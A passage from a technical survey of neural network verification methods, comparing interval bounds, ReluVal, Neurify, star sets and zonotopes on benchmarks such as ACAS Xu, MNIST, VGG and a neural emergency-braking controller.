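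Plain interval arithmetic gives the neurons the ranges 11 to 27 and 5 to 11, so it bounds the output between 0 and 22. The value 22 is unreachable because it would require x = 6 and y = 5 at the first neuron and x = 4 and y = 1 at the second. ReluVal subtracts the functions instead of the ranges. Both neurons are always on, so the output is x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16, and this proves the property.

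At an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the lower function with 0. If the upper function can also be negative, ReluVal replaces it with its largest value. Both bounds are then constants, so they no longer capture how the neuron depends on the inputs. In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, both neurons are unstable on the full square, and ReluVal gets an output range of 0 to 4, compared with 0 to 3 for approx-star.

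The loop has four steps:

1. Compute the output range on the current box.
2. If the range satisfies the property, the box is safe and needs no more work.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the midpoint of the box. If the output violates the property, stop and report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, halve the range of one input and repeat the loop on both halves, up to a preset limit.

To choose the input in step 4, ReluVal works backwards through the network and bounds the derivative of the output with respect to each input. A ReLU has derivative 1 if it is on, 0 if it is off, and somewhere from 0 to 1 if it is unstable. ReluVal multiplies the largest possible size of each derivative by the width of that input's range, and halves the input with the largest product. In the aircraft example, the products are 1 × 2 = 2 for x and 2 × 4 = 8 for y, so it would halve y. This is the right choice even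 with plain intervals, because halving y narrows the output range to [2, 20], while halving x narrows it only to [1, 21].

(The paper's algorithm listing uses the upper end of the derivative's range without taking absolute values. A program that follows it would treat an input with a strongly negative derivative as unimportant. The result would still be sound, but the program might waste many cuts.)

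The derivatives can also show that only the two ends of an input's range need checking. If the derivative with respect to that input never changes sign on the box, the output is largest at one end and smallest at the other. In the two-neuron network, the derivative with respect to x₁ lies between 0 and 2, so the output is largest at x₁ = 1. There, z₁ = 1 + x₂ and z₂ = 1 − x₂ are never negative, and the output is exactly 2. This proves y ≤ 2 without cutting the box, whereas approx-star can't prove that bound with any finite grid.

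In measurements on ReluVal, symbolic intervals cut the running time by up to 99.99 percent, the method of choosing which input to split by up to 96 percent, and the sign check by about 17 percent. The average number of successive halvings fell less, by 49, 11 and 0.5 percent respectively. Since each further halving can double the number of boxes, a slightly shallower search can save a lot of time.

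### Whether finitely many cuts are enough

As we saw with the grid, the error of interval bounds shrinks in proportion to the size of the boxes. If the property holds and the outputs stay at least a distance m from the unsafe set, every box passes once the boxes are small enough for the error to fall below m. If some input violates the property by a margin, the box containing it never passes, so ReluVal keeps halving it. As long as every side keeps shrinking, the box's midpoint eventually gets close enough to that input to violate the property too.

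Finitely many cuts are therefore enough in both cases, except again when the network's outputs reach the limit exactly. Because of this exception, the ReluVal paper's claim that refinement "always converges in finite steps" applies to reaching any chosen accuracy, not to reaching a verdict.

The number of pieces can be finite but still very large. In one test on an ACAS Xu network, only the distance to the intruder varied, from 400 to 10,000, and the network was supposed to advise a strong right turn throughout. ReluVal found that the network does so up to a distance of about 6,402 and fails beyond that. Locating this point took 262,144 pieces, because ReluVal was set to keep cutting until the pieces were extremely short. The exact star method would find the point by solving a linear inequality in the linear region that contains it.

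Unlike most star tools, ReluVal rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so floating-point errors can't make it report an unsafe network as safe. Its developers say that Reluplex, which does not do this, reported false violations of φ2 on N4_2 and N5_3, and that neither network actually violates the property. Bak and colleagues agree about N4_2 but list N5_3 as unsafe, so one of the two papers must be wrong about N5_3, unless the two groups tested different versions of it.

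### Neurify: tighter bounds and neuron splits

In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) changed both the bounds and the cuts. Their tool, Neurify, keeps linear functions at unstable neurons too, using the two sloping sides of the zonotope method's parallelogram as bounds. If a neuron's input lies between l and u, the upper bound's largest error drops from u to −lu/(u − l), which is half as large when l = −u. In the two-neuron network, the computed range changes from [0, 4] to [−1, 3], so the upper bound improves but the lower bound gets worse.

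When these bounds are too loose, Neurify picks the unstable neuron whose input affects the output most, again judged by derivatives, and splits the problem into one case with the neuron on and one with it off. For each case, an LP solver searches for an input in the box that satisfies the case's inequality and appears to violate the property under the relaxed bounds. If neither case has a solution, the network is safe. Otherwise, Neurify runs the network on the solution, and if the violation isn't real, it splits on another neuron. Like any branch and bound on neurons, this process must end.

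Neurify is not a box-cutting tool, although it was developed from one. It does cut inputs for changes in an image's brightness or contrast, where a single number controls all the pixels at once and Neurify can halve that number's range.

On the ACAS Xu networks, Wang and colleagues report that Neurify was about 20 times faster than ReluVal on average. For φ1 on all 45 networks, the total time fell from 14,603 seconds to 459. They attribute the speedup to the tighter bounds. They also added the two changes to ReluVal one at a time, using networks that recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels. With the new bounds, ReluVal decided 15 percent more cases on average within ten minutes. Replacing its box cuts with neuron splits then let it decide up to 65 percent more.

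### Uniform grids and partitions guided by samples

A uniform grid needs no rule for choosing cuts. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* uses one for controllers with tanh and other smooth activation functions, which many control engineers prefer to ReLU. Exact star analysis doesn't work on these networks because they have no linear regions, but their outputs can still be bounded over a small box. MaxSens, another grid method, bounds how much the network's output can change as the input varies within each cell. Liu and colleagues note that MaxSens's running time grows slowly with the number of layers but quickly with the number of inputs.

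The earlier comparison of guided partitions covered the order of the cuts. Everett and colleagues also varied the bounding method, which shows whether many loose bounds can replace one tight bound. The middle column of the table gives results for interval arithmetic with up to 100 runs per network, always cutting the worst box next. The last column gives results for a single run of CROWN, which keeps linear bounds, on the uncut box. The values are average errors of the lower bounds on the outputs of ten random networks.

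| Network | Intervals, up to 100 runs | CROWN, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, one hidden layer | 0.17 | 0.215 |
| Two inputs, several hidden layers | 30.7 | 0.90 |
| Four inputs, one hidden layer | 13.3 | 4.51 |

Cutting the input box made up for loose bounds only on the shallow network with two inputs. In a deeper network, interval arithmetic adds error at every layer, and 100 boxes are too few to remove it. With four inputs, the same number of boxes divides each input's range into fewer pieces. The table compares runs rather than running time, which favors CROWN somewhat because an interval run takes less time.

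Whether it is better to cut the worst box first depends on the network and the measure. With CROWN bounds on the shallow two-input network, the worst-first order gave an average error of 0.0035 for the lower bounds, while the older order, which takes the next box from its list, gave 0.0013. For the convex hull of the outputs, the smallest convex region that contains them, worst-first was better, with 0.067 against 0.109. On the deeper network, worst-first was better on both measures.

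Everett and colleagues also tried a version meant to leave the unimportant part of the input set uncut. It runs sample inputs, picks one whose output lies near the middle of the sampled outputs, and grows a box around that input for as long as the computed outputs stay within the sampled range. Only the rest of the input set then needs cutting. This made almost no difference in the two-second test, where it used 275 boxes instead of 280 and had the same error of 1.8 percent.

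### Property 9: boxes against stars

Property φ9 applies only to the network N3_3, where it holds. Bak and colleagues ran five tools on this property, all on the same laptop. One of them, ERAN, passes zonotopes through the network and can also call an exact solver that represents neurons' on and off states with yes-or-no variables. Marabou is the successor of Reluplex.

| Tool | Approach | Time for φ9 (seconds) |
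|---|---|---|
| nnenum | Exact stars, 338,600 in all | 88 |
| ERAN | 6,300 boxes, zonotopes and an exact solver | 318 |
| Neurify | Linear bounds, then splits | 393 |
| NNV | Exact stars, 338,600 in all | 12,576 |
| Marabou | Modified simplex method | 15,235 |

Using boxes is faster than enumeration only if analysing a box takes less time than processing the stars it replaces. ERAN took 318 seconds for 6,300 boxes, or about 50 milliseconds per box. nnenum took about 0.26 milliseconds per star, so it could process 194 stars in that time. There were only 54 stars per box, so enumeration was faster. NNV, however, took 37 milliseconds per star, which made the boxes about 40 times faster than its enumeration. Bak and colleagues point out that without their optimisations, one would have drawn the opposite conclusion about which kind of method suits this benchmark.

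ERAN's time is also too favourable because it leaves out the search for the number 6,300, which was written into the program for this property. Nobody measured how long that search took. The exact star method has no such setting, whereas with ERAN a coarser grid might have left boxes that zonotopes can't decide, and a finer one would have taken longer.

None of the five tools relies on box cuts alone, since ERAN adds an exact solver and Neurify splits neurons. ReluVal uses only box cuts, and in a test by Wang and colleagues it took 15,640 seconds for φ9, compared with 921 for Neurify. They used a different machine, so these times aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but the gap between ReluVal and nnenum is too large for hardware to explain.

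Exact enumeration's advantage on φ9 is not typical. Among the other properties that apply to a single network, Neurify was faster than nnenum on φ6 (4 seconds against 143), φ7 (804 against 5,948) and φ10 (1 against 12), and about equal on φ5. Exact enumeration was faster only on φ8, where nnenum found a violation in 0.7 seconds and Neurify found one in 64.

### Property 1: when a rough bound is enough

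For φ1, Neurify was faster on all 45 networks. It took 0.1 to 47 seconds per network and 281 seconds in total, while nnenum took 10 to 408 seconds per network and about 4,700 seconds in total. Even a very rough bound proves this property.

Comparing with φ2 isolates this effect, because the two properties have the same input box. Both properties hold on the following networks, so only the position of the unsafe set differs.

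| Network | nnenum, φ1 | nnenum, φ2 | Neurify, φ1 | Neurify, φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1_1 | 10 s | 10 s | 0.1 s | 0.6 s |
| N1_8 | 27 s | 27 s | 0.1 s | 23 s |
| N3_3 | 84 s | 83 s | 1 s | over 600 s |
| N4_2 | 124 s | 125 s | 3 s | over 600 s |

Only Neurify's running time depends on the distance to the unsafe set, which can make it grow from a second to more than ten minutes on the same network.

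The result for φ1 seems to be due to Neurify's tighter bound rather than to cutting boxes alone. ReluVal, which cuts boxes with a very loose bound, took a total of 14,603 seconds for φ1. This is about three times nnenum's total, again on a different machine, so cutting boxes with such a loose bound was apparently no faster than enumeration here.

On networks that violate φ2, Neurify found 29 of the 39 violations in 0.2 seconds or less but ran out of time on five. nnenum needed at most 24 seconds for any of those five. A program that can run both methods at once would do well on a mix of cases like this.

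### Choosing a cut at each step

A verifier can also use both kinds of cut in the same analysis. Which cut is better depends on the property, and the two-neuron network, whose true maximum is 2, is an example. The table gives the number of pieces that approx-star needs to prove an upper limit on y, first when we halve the ranges of x₁ and x₂ in turn on the boxes that fail, then when we split neurons on the stars that fail.

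| Limit to prove | Boxes | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 3 | 1 | 1 |
| y ≤ 2.7 | 2 | 3 |
| y ≤ 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| y ≤ 2.1 | 13 | 3 |
| y ≤ 2 | no finite number | 3 |

Cutting the input box works better when the limit has some slack, because a single halving tightens both triangles. When the limit is tight, it is better to split neurons, since each split removes a triangle completely.

Combining input cuts with neuron splits can avoid the main drawbacks of each. After one cut in x₁, the left half passes for every limit in the table. A cut in x₂ divides the right half into two quadrants, each with only one unstable neuron, and splitting that neuron makes the analysis of each quadrant exact. This gives five pieces in total and proves even y ≤ 2. In larger networks too, it makes sense to cut the input first, while many neurons are unstable and one cut can settle several of them, and to split neurons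 once few unstable ones are left.

Choosing which input to cut is harder to do automatically. ReluVal's derivative rule would cut x₁ first in this network, since the products are 2 × 2 = 4 for x₁ and 1 × 2 = 2 for x₂. But with ReluVal's bounds, halving x₁ leaves the upper limit at 4, whereas halving x₂ lowers it to 3. The derivative measures how strongly an input affects the output, not how much it contributes to the error. The width estimate in *BernBRS*, from 2026, doesn't help either, because each input accounts for half the width at both neurons.

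Another option is to try every possible cut and keep the one that lowers the bound most. For an ACAS Xu network, that could mean up to 305 trial runs per step, one for each input and neuron. Because this method looks only one step ahead, it can also miss cuts that help only in combination. In the two-neuron network, halving x₁ lowers approx-star's bound, but splitting at z₁ alone does not. The program would therefore cut the input, although two neuron splits would have finished the proof of y ≤ 2.1.

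Splitting the input box is largely impractical for networks with many inputs. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would create 2^784 boxes, while the smallest digit network that Wang and colleagues tested has 48 hidden neurons and so at most 2^48 activation patterns. Neurify also analysed Android malware detectors with 545,334 inputs and as few as 100 hidden neurons.

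## Image classifiers, where the input has too many dimensions to cut

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a picture of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Halving every pixel's range creates 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236. Halving the ranges of only 20 pixels still creates more than a million boxes, and if all pixels contribute equally to a neuron's range, that range is only 1.3 percent narrower on each box.

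### Few pixels, few coefficients

The number of possible cuts depends on the number of coefficients in the input star, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels. If an attacker can change 15 pixels, the star has 15 coefficients, and the other 769 pixels are constants in its centre. If the attacker can only change the brightness of the whole picture, which is the case in which Neurify cuts inputs, the star needs only one coefficient. Its basis vector has a 1 for every pixel, and the input set is a line segment.

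Exact analysis also gets easier. A first layer of 100 neurons can cut the segment, which has one coefficient, into at most 101 pieces, while the limit for a set with 784 coefficients is 2^100.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* uses this to study one dangerous confusion at a time, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign. Its method ranks the pixels by their influence on that confusion. It then runs a binary search with star analysis to find how many of the top-ranked pixels can change by ε without causing the confusion. For 784 pixels, the search takes about ten runs of the analysis. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the other pixels.

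### The 2019 test with every pixel free

Tran and colleagues tested the harder case of image classifiers in 2019, using five MNIST networks and a single image of the digit one. They let every pixel change by up to δ and searched in steps of 0.0001 for the largest δ at which each method could still prove that the network's classification would stay the same.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Zonotopes | DeepPoly-style bounds | Approx-star | Exact star method |
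|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 | at least 0.0058 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 | over one hour |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | over one hour |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | over one hour |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | over one hour |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a disturbance of 0.0048 is little more than one of the 255 steps between black and white. On the smallest network, the exact method ran out of memory above 0.0058, so approx-star's result is at least 17 percent below the true limit. For the other four networks, the test doesn't show how far the approximate results are from the true limits.

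The three relaxations agree on the two networks with one hidden layer. This is partly because the first layer's inputs are affine functions of a box, so all three methods start from the same exact ranges. The relaxations also share the triangle's upper side, and no second hidden layer magnifies their remaining differences.

Even so, nothing guarantees exact agreement. The lower sides, which differ, affect the upper bound on the output through neurons with negative output weights, and the lower bound through neurons with positive ones. In the MNIST test, the disturbances were small, so probably few neurons were unstable. The step of 0.0001 is three to four percent of the values found, which is enough to hide a small difference.

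### How a star carries a picture

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the picture. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights, sums the products and adds an offset. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* adapts stars to these networks. An ImageStar stores the centre as an anchor image and the basis vectors as a list of generator images, and keeps the usual predicate on the coefficients.

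Convolution is an affine map, so it transforms an ImageStar without error. The program applies the filter and its offset to the anchor image, and the filter alone to each generator image. The paper's example is a 4 × 4 image in which the pixel in the first row and second column can change by up to 2. Its single generator image has a 1 at that pixel and zeros elsewhere. The filter has weights 1 and 1 in its top row and −1 and 0 in its bottom row, and it moves two pixels at a time. It turns the generator image into a 2 × 2 image with a 1 in the top left corner. Average pooling, which replaces each block of pixels with its mean, works the same way.

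Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each block instead, which can force a split. In the example, the disturbed pixel has the value 4 + α, with α between −2 and 2, and the largest other pixel in its block has the value 3. The maximum is 4 + α if α ≥ −1, and 3 otherwise, so the exact method splits the ImageStar at α = −1. In the worst case, any pixel could be the largest in its block. A layer that pools 2 × 2 blocks into a 12 × 12 picture could then produce 4^144 stars, or about 5 × 10^86.

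The approximate method introduces a new coefficient β for the maximum, with the inequalities β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6. The upper bound is looser than necessary. The maximum equals 3 + ReLU(1 + α), so we could use the triangle relaxation, which replaces β ≤ 6 with β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α. The region with the flat bound has five times the area of the triangle.

### Digits with a few dark pixels

The ImageStar experiments include three convolutional MNIST networks and 100 pictures. The attack darkens every pixel brighter than a threshold d to a small range of near-black values whose width depends on δ. With d = 240, it affects 25 pixels on average. The table shows the results for the medium-sized network at this threshold.

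| δ | Proved with DeepPoly-style bounds | Time | Proved with approximate ImageStars | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 69% | 302 s | 90% | 103 s |
| 0.01 | 49% | 1,451 s | 89% | 705 s |
| 0.015 | 38% | 3,148 s | 88% | 2,462 s |

When δ triples, ImageStars still prove almost as many cases but take 24 times as long, because more neurons become unstable. The zonotope method proved no cases on any of the three networks. As in the earlier test, both comparison methods were reimplementations inside NNV.

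### VGG: a large network and a very small input set

The same paper analyses VGG16 and VGG19, two classifiers for colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. For each of 20 photographs of bell peppers, an attack program called DeepFool produced an altered picture that the network misclassifies. The input set is a short piece of the line from the original picture to the altered one, so the ImageStar starts with one coefficient.

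On one photograph, both star methods proved VGG16 robust in about a minute at every point tested. For VGG19, halfway along the line and on the longer of the two pieces tested, the exact method took 1,770 seconds and the approximate method took 197. At 98 percent of the way along, the exact method found images that the network classifies as a strawberry, while the approximate method could only return "unknown".

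These proofs cover large networks but only tiny input sets. The shorter pieces each cover one ten-millionth of the line. At a minute per piece, covering the whole line would take about 19 years. The paper concludes that all methods, including its own, scale to large networks only when the input set is small, and that network size gets too much attention in the literature.

Memory and running time limit how large the sets can be. If 100 neurons in VGG19's first ReLU layer are unstable, the next layer receives 100 generator images with 224 × 224 × 64 values each, which take up about 2.4 GB. Most of the running time goes to the linear programs in the ReLU and max-pooling layers, and little to the convolutions.

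### Skipping linear programs

Relax-star, NNV's relaxed version of approx-star, saves time by skipping some of these linear programs. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) applies relaxed reachability to networks that label every pixel of a picture, for example as road or pavement. The method computes exact ranges for only some of the neurons that may be unstable. For the others, it adds up the separate ranges of the coefficients, as for a zonotope.

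The result remains sound, but the triangles become larger. For the extra neuron ReLU(y − 2.5) in the two-neuron network, the estimate triples the triangle's area. The loss of precision is smallest if the program solves LPs only for the neurons with the largest estimated triangles.

The example in VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, a page of the NNV documentation, uses a relaxation factor of 0.5, halfway between full precision and full speed. The page warns that even relaxed reachability may be intractable on large street-scene networks. It recommends conformal prediction instead, which uses samples to give a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability and is therefore weaker than a proof. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) uses probabilistic guarantees for the same reason.

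### Storing only the nonzero pixels

Tran, Choi and colleagues reduce memory use in *StarV*. The generator image for a single attacked pixel has only one nonzero entry, which a 3 × 3 filter spreads over at most nine positions per channel. Their tool, StarV, therefore stores the generators as a sparse matrix, which lists only the nonzero entries and their positions, and performs convolution directly on this list. For VGG16 with 20 attacked pixels, memory use fell from 0.59 GB to 38.91 MB, a factor of about 15 (the paper reports 18).

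They then attacked between 200 and 3,000 pixels of a photograph of corn. StarV proved VGG16 robust in all four cases. NNV, DeepPoly and StarV's ordinary ImageStars ran out of memory every time, and Marabou exceeded the 12-hour limit. The times below are for the faster of StarV's two sparse formats. nnenum ran on a version of the network that the paper calls "relufied", presumably with max-pooling rewritten as ReLUs.

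| Attacked pixels | Coefficients of the output star | StarV, sparse | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 358 | 643 s | 744 s |
| 400 | 642 | 1,089 s | 1,355 s |
| 1,000 | 1,613 | 2,512 s | over 12 hours |
| 3,000 | 4,871 | 7,709 s | out of memory |

Each pixel could change by only 0.001/255, a thousandth of one brightness step. An ordinary image file stores whole steps, so no other ordinary file is in the set StarV verified. The result shows that sparse storage can save memory, but it is little evidence about the network's resistance to attacks. Sparse storage doesn't always save time, either. On the large MNIST network, StarV's ordinary ImageStars were faster than both sparse formats.

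### Curved approximations instead of cuts

If the input box has too many dimensions to cut, one can improve the approximation of the neurons instead. *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) does this with polynomial zonotopes. These are zonotopes whose formula may also contain powers and products of coefficients, such as α₁² or α₁α₂, so they can have curved boundaries.

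The method first approximates every activation function by a straight line with an error margin. If the computed output set overlaps the unsafe set, the method multiplies each neuron's error by its sensitivity, which is how strongly a small change there affects the output. It then approximates the neurons with the largest products by higher-degree polynomials and repeats the analysis, without ever splitting the input set.

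The two-neuron network shows the gain from one such step. Both neurons have inputs between −2 and 2. The best straight line for ReLU on this range has an error of 1/2, while the parabola z²/4 + z/2 + 1/8 has an error of only 1/8. Adding the two parabolas gives

y ≤ (x₁² + x₂²)/2 + x₁ + 1/2,

which is at most 2.5. Approx-star needed three boxes or three stars to prove that limit.

Higher degrees help less with ReLU, because a polynomial can't reproduce the kink. A cubic is no more accurate than the parabola, and a polynomial of degree four only roughly halves the parabola's error. The method works better with smooth functions such as the S-shaped sigmoid, which Ladner and Althoff used in most of their tests. They compared several rules for choosing where to refine, using random sigmoid networks. The rule based on the product of error and sensitivity gave the tightest result on 46 of the 50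 networks with at least eight layers, counting linear and activation layers separately. Raising the degree for a whole layer usually worked better than raising it for selected neurons, since the highest degree in a layer determines how many terms the set has.

They also tested the method on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons. They took ten images that they could verify with straight lines at a disturbance of 0.012 per pixel, and increased the disturbance until straight lines failed. Refinement still succeeded, in 48 seconds on average, at disturbances that ranged from 0.0125 to 0.0257 in the six cases listed. The largest is more than twice the original 0.012, but straight lines had also worked for part of that increase.

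With curved sets, 784 coefficients already give 307,720 possible products of degree two, so the program has to merge terms, which adds error. An LP is also not enough to find the exact range of a polynomial, so the method estimates it. The method returns only "verified" or "unknown" and doesn't search for counterexamples.

### Discarding inputs that are already safe

Even a failed proof usually shows that part of the input set is safe. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, remove that part and analyse the rest again. Their tool passes a zonotope through the network, so the output has the form

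y = c + V₁α + V₂ε,

where α contains the coefficients of the input and ε those that the relaxations added, all between −1 and 1. If the unsafe set is Ay ≤ b, every unsafe input must satisfy

(AV₁)α ≤ b − Ac + |AV₂|1.

The last term adds up the absolute values in each row of AV₂, which allows for the worst approximation error. The tool computes a smaller box around the inputs that satisfy these inequalities and repeats the analysis there. The relaxations are tighter on the smaller box, so the next pass can remove more inputs. If no inputs remain, the network is safe.

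Suppose that outputs of 2.5 or more are unsafe in the two-neuron network. The parallelograms for the whole square give y ≤ x₁ + 2, so any unsafe input must have x₁ ≥ 0.5. We keep only that quarter of the square, where z₁ and z₂ both range from −0.5 to 2. The new bound is y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so two passes prove the network safe without a split.

The same procedure takes five passes for a limit of 2.1, eight for 2.01 and eleven for 2.001, whereas the uniform grid needed 100, 10,000 and a million boxes. This network is unusually favourable because its highest outputs all lie along one edge of the square, and each pass can move the opposite edge closer.

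On the ACAS Xu networks, refinement reduced the average number of subproblems that Koller and colleagues' tool had to analyse from 24,785.6 to 1,024.3 for φ3, a factor of 24, and from 1,073.4 to 406.1 for φ1. This version carries the unsafe set back one layer at a time, so at each layer only the errors from later layers count. Carrying it back in one step left 1,983.0 subproblems for φ3. The tool needs only matrix operations, which run fast on graphics processors, but it does not use the tighter triangle relaxation or the star's exact LP bounds.

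This comparison was made only on ACAS Xu, so the saving on images is unknown. On cora, an image benchmark from the 2024 verification competition, the tool verified 18 instances and found counterexamples in 126. When a pass is inconclusive, the tool still splits the input by halving the range of one dimension, and on images it has to succeed after few such splits.

The tool also keeps only a box around the remaining inputs, which limits how far it can narrow them down. If outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe in the two-neuron network, the unsafe inputs fill 9/64 of the square. The smallest box around them fills a quarter of the square, and the tool can't get below that however many passes it makes.

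## Splitting the initial states of a system controlled by a network

Splitting the input set is practical again when the network controls a physical system, because many controllers have only a few inputs, such as a distance and a speed. Feedback adds a new difficulty, because the network's output changes the system's state, and the new state is the network's next input. An analysis of 50 time steps passes a set through the network 50 times, and any error in the set after one step enters the network at the next step.

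### How errors return as inputs

Engineers call the system under control the plant. If the plant is linear, its state x changes from one step to the next by

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, with uₖ = F(xₖ),

where u is the command from the network F. The analysis passes the set of states through F to get a set of commands, combines the two sets to get the next set of states, and repeats.

Combining the set of states with the set of commands carelessly can make the computed range far too large. For example, suppose a plant follows xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ, its single state x starts between −1 and 1, and the network always commands u = −x/2. (Two ReLU neurons are enough, since −x/2 = (ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x))/2.) The true state halves at every step. An analysis that finds the exact range of commands, −0.5 to 0.5, but doesn't track which command belongs to which state has to allow for the command 0.5 at x = 1, although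 the network commands −0.5 there. The computed range after one step is therefore −1.5 to 1.5, and it grows by a factor of 1.5 at every later step.

Splitting the initial interval into n equal pieces reduces this error. The centre of each piece moves correctly, but its radius still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, so the largest computed value of |x| after k steps is

(1 − 1/n)/2ᵏ + 1.5ᵏ/n.

| Steps | True maximum of \|x\| | 1 piece | 16 pieces | 64 pieces |
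|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.6 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 3.6 | 0.90 |

After ten steps, the bound from 16 pieces is one-sixteenth of the bound from one piece, but it is still larger than the starting set. Since 1.5⁷ is about 17, splitting into 16 pieces delays the growth by only about seven steps.

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, measured the same loss on a system with two states over five steps. They bounded the network with CROWN in two methods. The method that allowed every command at every state had an error of 654,556, while the method that kept the link between state and command had an error of 1,590 and was slightly faster. (The error is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus 1.)

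### What stars add when the plant is linear

A star keeps this link automatically. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, use the fact that the exact star method describes a network's inputs and outputs with the same coefficients α. If the states are c + Vα and one star of commands is c̃ + Ṽα with predicate P̃, the next states form the star

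(Ac + Bc̃, AV + BṼ, P̃).

The predicate P̃ already restricts α to the states that lead to these commands, so the combination adds no error. In the example with u = −x/2, V is [1] and Ṽ is [−1/2], so the new basis is [1/2], which is correct.

Over k steps, the exact method in effect analyses one deep network made of k copies of the controller with linear maps between them, so the number of stars can grow at every step. To stop this growth, Tran and colleagues also offer an approximate scheme, distinct from approx-star. It runs the exact star method within each step, encloses all the resulting stars in one box, and starts the next step from that box. The scheme keeps the relation between state and command within each step, but the box discards the relations between the coordinates of the state before the next step begins.

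How much accuracy this loses depends on the plant. Suppose the plant turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, and the initial set is a square centred there. Enclosing a square turned by 45 degrees takes a box √2 times as wide. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Cutting the initial square into 16 smaller squares reduces the factor to 4.75. A star represents the turned square exactly, because the rotation only turns its basis vectors.

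For a car approaching an obstacle at constant speed, however, boxes give the exact range of distances at every step. In the true set, the largest distance always occurs at the lowest speed and the smallest at the highest, and the box's bounds come from these same combinations.

### Emergency braking

Tran and colleagues applied both schemes to a car that has to stop behind a stationary vehicle. Its state consists of the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v, and each time step lasts 1/15 of a second:

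dₖ₊₁ = dₖ − vₖ/15, vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + uₖ/15.

A network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU neurons takes d and v as inputs and outputs a braking force. It was trained in the driving simulator CARLA by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards and penalties. A second network, with 80 neurons, converts the braking force and the speed into the acceleration u.

The second network's two inputs, the braking force and the speed, depend on each other, so preserving this dependence is especially important. Methods based on intervals or ordinary polyhedra do not preserve it, and their computed sets became too large to be useful after only two steps. Stars describe both inputs with the same coefficients, so they can represent the network's input set exactly.

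The safety requirement is that, at every step, the time to a collision at the current acceleration is longer than the time the car would take to stop under full braking, about v/12.5 seconds at speed v. The time to collision is a nonlinear function of the state, so Tran and colleagues bounded it using the computed ranges of distance, speed and acceleration.

They proved the car safe for 60 steps, or four seconds, from every initial state with a distance between 97 and 97.5 metres and a speed between 25.2 and 25.5 metres per second. In a simulated run from nearly the same start, the car stopped after 128 steps, 1.88 metres from the obstacle, so the proof covers a little less than half of the braking manoeuvre. It shows that full braking would still work at any time in those four seconds, but not that the network will eventually stop the car.

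For 50 steps, the exact scheme took 831 seconds and the approximate scheme took 104. For five steps, the times were closer, at about 12 and 10 seconds, because the exact scheme had few stars at first. The approximate scheme's ranges were almost exact for the first 45 steps and slightly too wide in the last five. Repeating the two networks over 50 steps is equivalent to running a single network of about 8,000 neurons, and exact analysis was possible partly because that network has only two inputs.

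To find out which other initial states are safe, Tran and colleagues divided the distances from 10 to 100 metres into nine strips. In each strip they raised the upper limit on the initial speed until they could no longer prove safety over 50 steps. The last column of the table gives the highest speed from which full braking would stop the car in time if it started at the near end of the strip. This speed is calculated from their estimate that a full stop from speed v takes v²/25 metres, and is capped at their general speed limit of 35 metres per second.

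| Initial distance (m) | Highest speed proved safe (m/s) | Limit with full braking (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 4 | 15.8 |
| 20–30 | 7 | 22.4 |
| 30–40 | 8 | 27.4 |
| 40–50 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 50–60 | 15 | 35 |
| 60–70 | 19 | 35 |
| 70–80 | 21 | 35 |
| 80–90 | 24 | 35 |
| 90–100 | 26 | 35 |

Without the division, a single speed limit for the whole range would have been about 4 metres per second at best, because it would have to be safe at 10 metres too. Each strip's limit must likewise be safe at every distance in the strip. A car 19 metres away gets the limit of 4 only because the proof must also hold at 10 metres, so narrower strips could raise the limits at their far ends.

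The method proves only that the states inside these nine rectangles are safe, although the paper's abstract claims to determine the entire safe region. The search stops when a proof fails, and either approximation error or the controller itself can cause that failure. The controller may be partly responsible for the low limits at short distances. Every training run began at about 100 metres with a speed of 25 to 28 metres per second, so little in its training would have taught the network to brake hard from a short distance.

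### Linearising a curved plant or controller

Most plants are nonlinear. The acceleration of a pendulum, for example, depends on the sine of its angle θ. To use stars or zonotopes, one replaces a smooth function f by its tangent at the centre θ₀ of the current set and adds a remainder that bounds the error. On an interval of radius r around θ₀,

|f(θ) − f(θ₀) − f′(θ₀)(θ − θ₀)| ≤ Mr²/2,

where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative on the interval. For the sine, M is at most 1, so the error is at most r²/2. This gives 0.08 for r = 0.4 and 0.02 for r = 0.2.

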